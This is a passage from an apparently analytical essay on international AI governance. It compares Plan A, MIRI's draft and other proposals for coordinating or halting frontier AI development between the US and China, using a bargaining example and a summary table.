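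Open research creates a further problem because a secret project can use the published algorithms. MIRI's draft uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to match an existing model by two-thirds each year. If published algorithms improved at that rate, a project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips could match the training capacity that all of those chips had at the start in a little under four years. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to need more than a decade, but this depends on the agreement also slowing algorithmic progress. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

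One contributor to the plan's publication would rather limit the supply of chips. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, he estimated that heavy restrictions on compute might gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms continued to improve. One of the plan's authors wrote in the same discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Both alternatives would leave less compute for a renewed race, but countries would also have less prosperity to lose by leaving the agreement.

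A reader of the original announcement doubted that private ownership would survive such a deal. The reader argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would not leave it to companies, and one that did not would have no reason to sign. This overlooks a middle course, since governments already let private contractors build nuclear submarines under strict supervision. Even so, the plan's competing companies might become much less independent under a treaty.

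The scenario also deliberately leaves out the most obvious obstacle of 2026, which is persuading an American president to seek an agreement. *Introducing Plan A* says that its authors let America make only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically, so they still have to show why China would agree. They put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

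Kokotajlo has since concluded that the United States should regulate its own companies first, which would also slow the Chinese companies that build on their work, and then invite China to adopt similar rules. Only the US government would have to agree at the start, but like Amodei's plan, this would give up part of the American lead before China had promised anything.

### When a balance between projects helps agreement

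Plan A predicts that countries will cooperate more easily when no single country can win the whole prize. The bargaining example in the last section shows why this could be right. The two countries' hopes of winning a prize of 100 left no room for a deal.

Suppose instead that each country would keep 40 whatever happened, because its companies would stay close to the frontier, and that only the remaining 20 was at stake. With the same estimates of winning (80 per cent for the United States and 50 for China) and the same cost of 10, the United States would expect 40 + 16 − 10 = 46 from racing, and China 40 + 10 − 10 = 40. An agreement could give them 100 in total, more than the 86 they would expect from racing. When winning matters less, a deal is possible even if both governments remain too optimistic about their chances. With these estimates and costs, the amount at stake must be less than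 about 67.

Extra projects have this effect only if they spread capability between the rival countries, as Chinese open-weight models do to some extent. Five closely matched American companies guarantee China nothing if all of them are far ahead of it, while one strong project in each country could be enough. The effect also depends on a small lead not being decisive. In a fast takeoff, a country one month behind could lose everything, and the whole 100 would again be at stake.

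Some rules could preserve a balance between projects without merging them. Forethought suggests requiring the leading company to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute. If compute doubles every six months and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gap represents about 11 months of progress. In a faster takeoff it would represent less time, so the rule would automatically allow the leader a shorter lead. But selling weights to a foreign rival would be much harder to accept than selling them to another American company.

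Spreading capability also has a drawback that the bargaining example leaves out. Plan A would start with two governments whose consent is essential and help others reach the frontier. By 2035 several more countries might be able to break out, and each would need a reason not to. Although a balance between a few powers may make a first agreement easier to reach, a later one may be harder to keep if AI has spread more widely.

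### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Frontier projects | Who must consent | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led project, terms afterwards (Aschenbrenner) | One in the West, plus any rivals | The US and its allies, then China | Theft or attack before the lead is decisive; terms that China does not trust |
| Several regulated Western projects (Forethought's tentative preference) | Several | The US government | Weak regulation; theft from the least secure company |
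| Agreement not to build superintelligence (Katzke and Futerman) | None aimed at superintelligence | The US and China, then any other capable state | A government that values winning; commercial work that inspectors cannot tell apart |
| Exclusive joint project (CERN or Intelsat model) | One | Every state able to build its own | Disputes over control; a member that leaves with the knowledge |
| Joint project without the US and China (*Blueprint for multinational AI development*) | One more than now | The countries taking part | Cost; falling too far behind to matter |
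| Threatened sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Any number | Nobody | A hidden or very fast takeoff; many dispersed projects; a mistaken attack |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Many, in several countries | The US and China, then chip-making states and others | Deadlock over the ceiling; secret projects; misuse of the power to destroy compute |
| Near-total halt (MIRI's draft, Plan S) | None | The US and China, then nearly everyone | Secret research; algorithms that need few chips; loss of political support |
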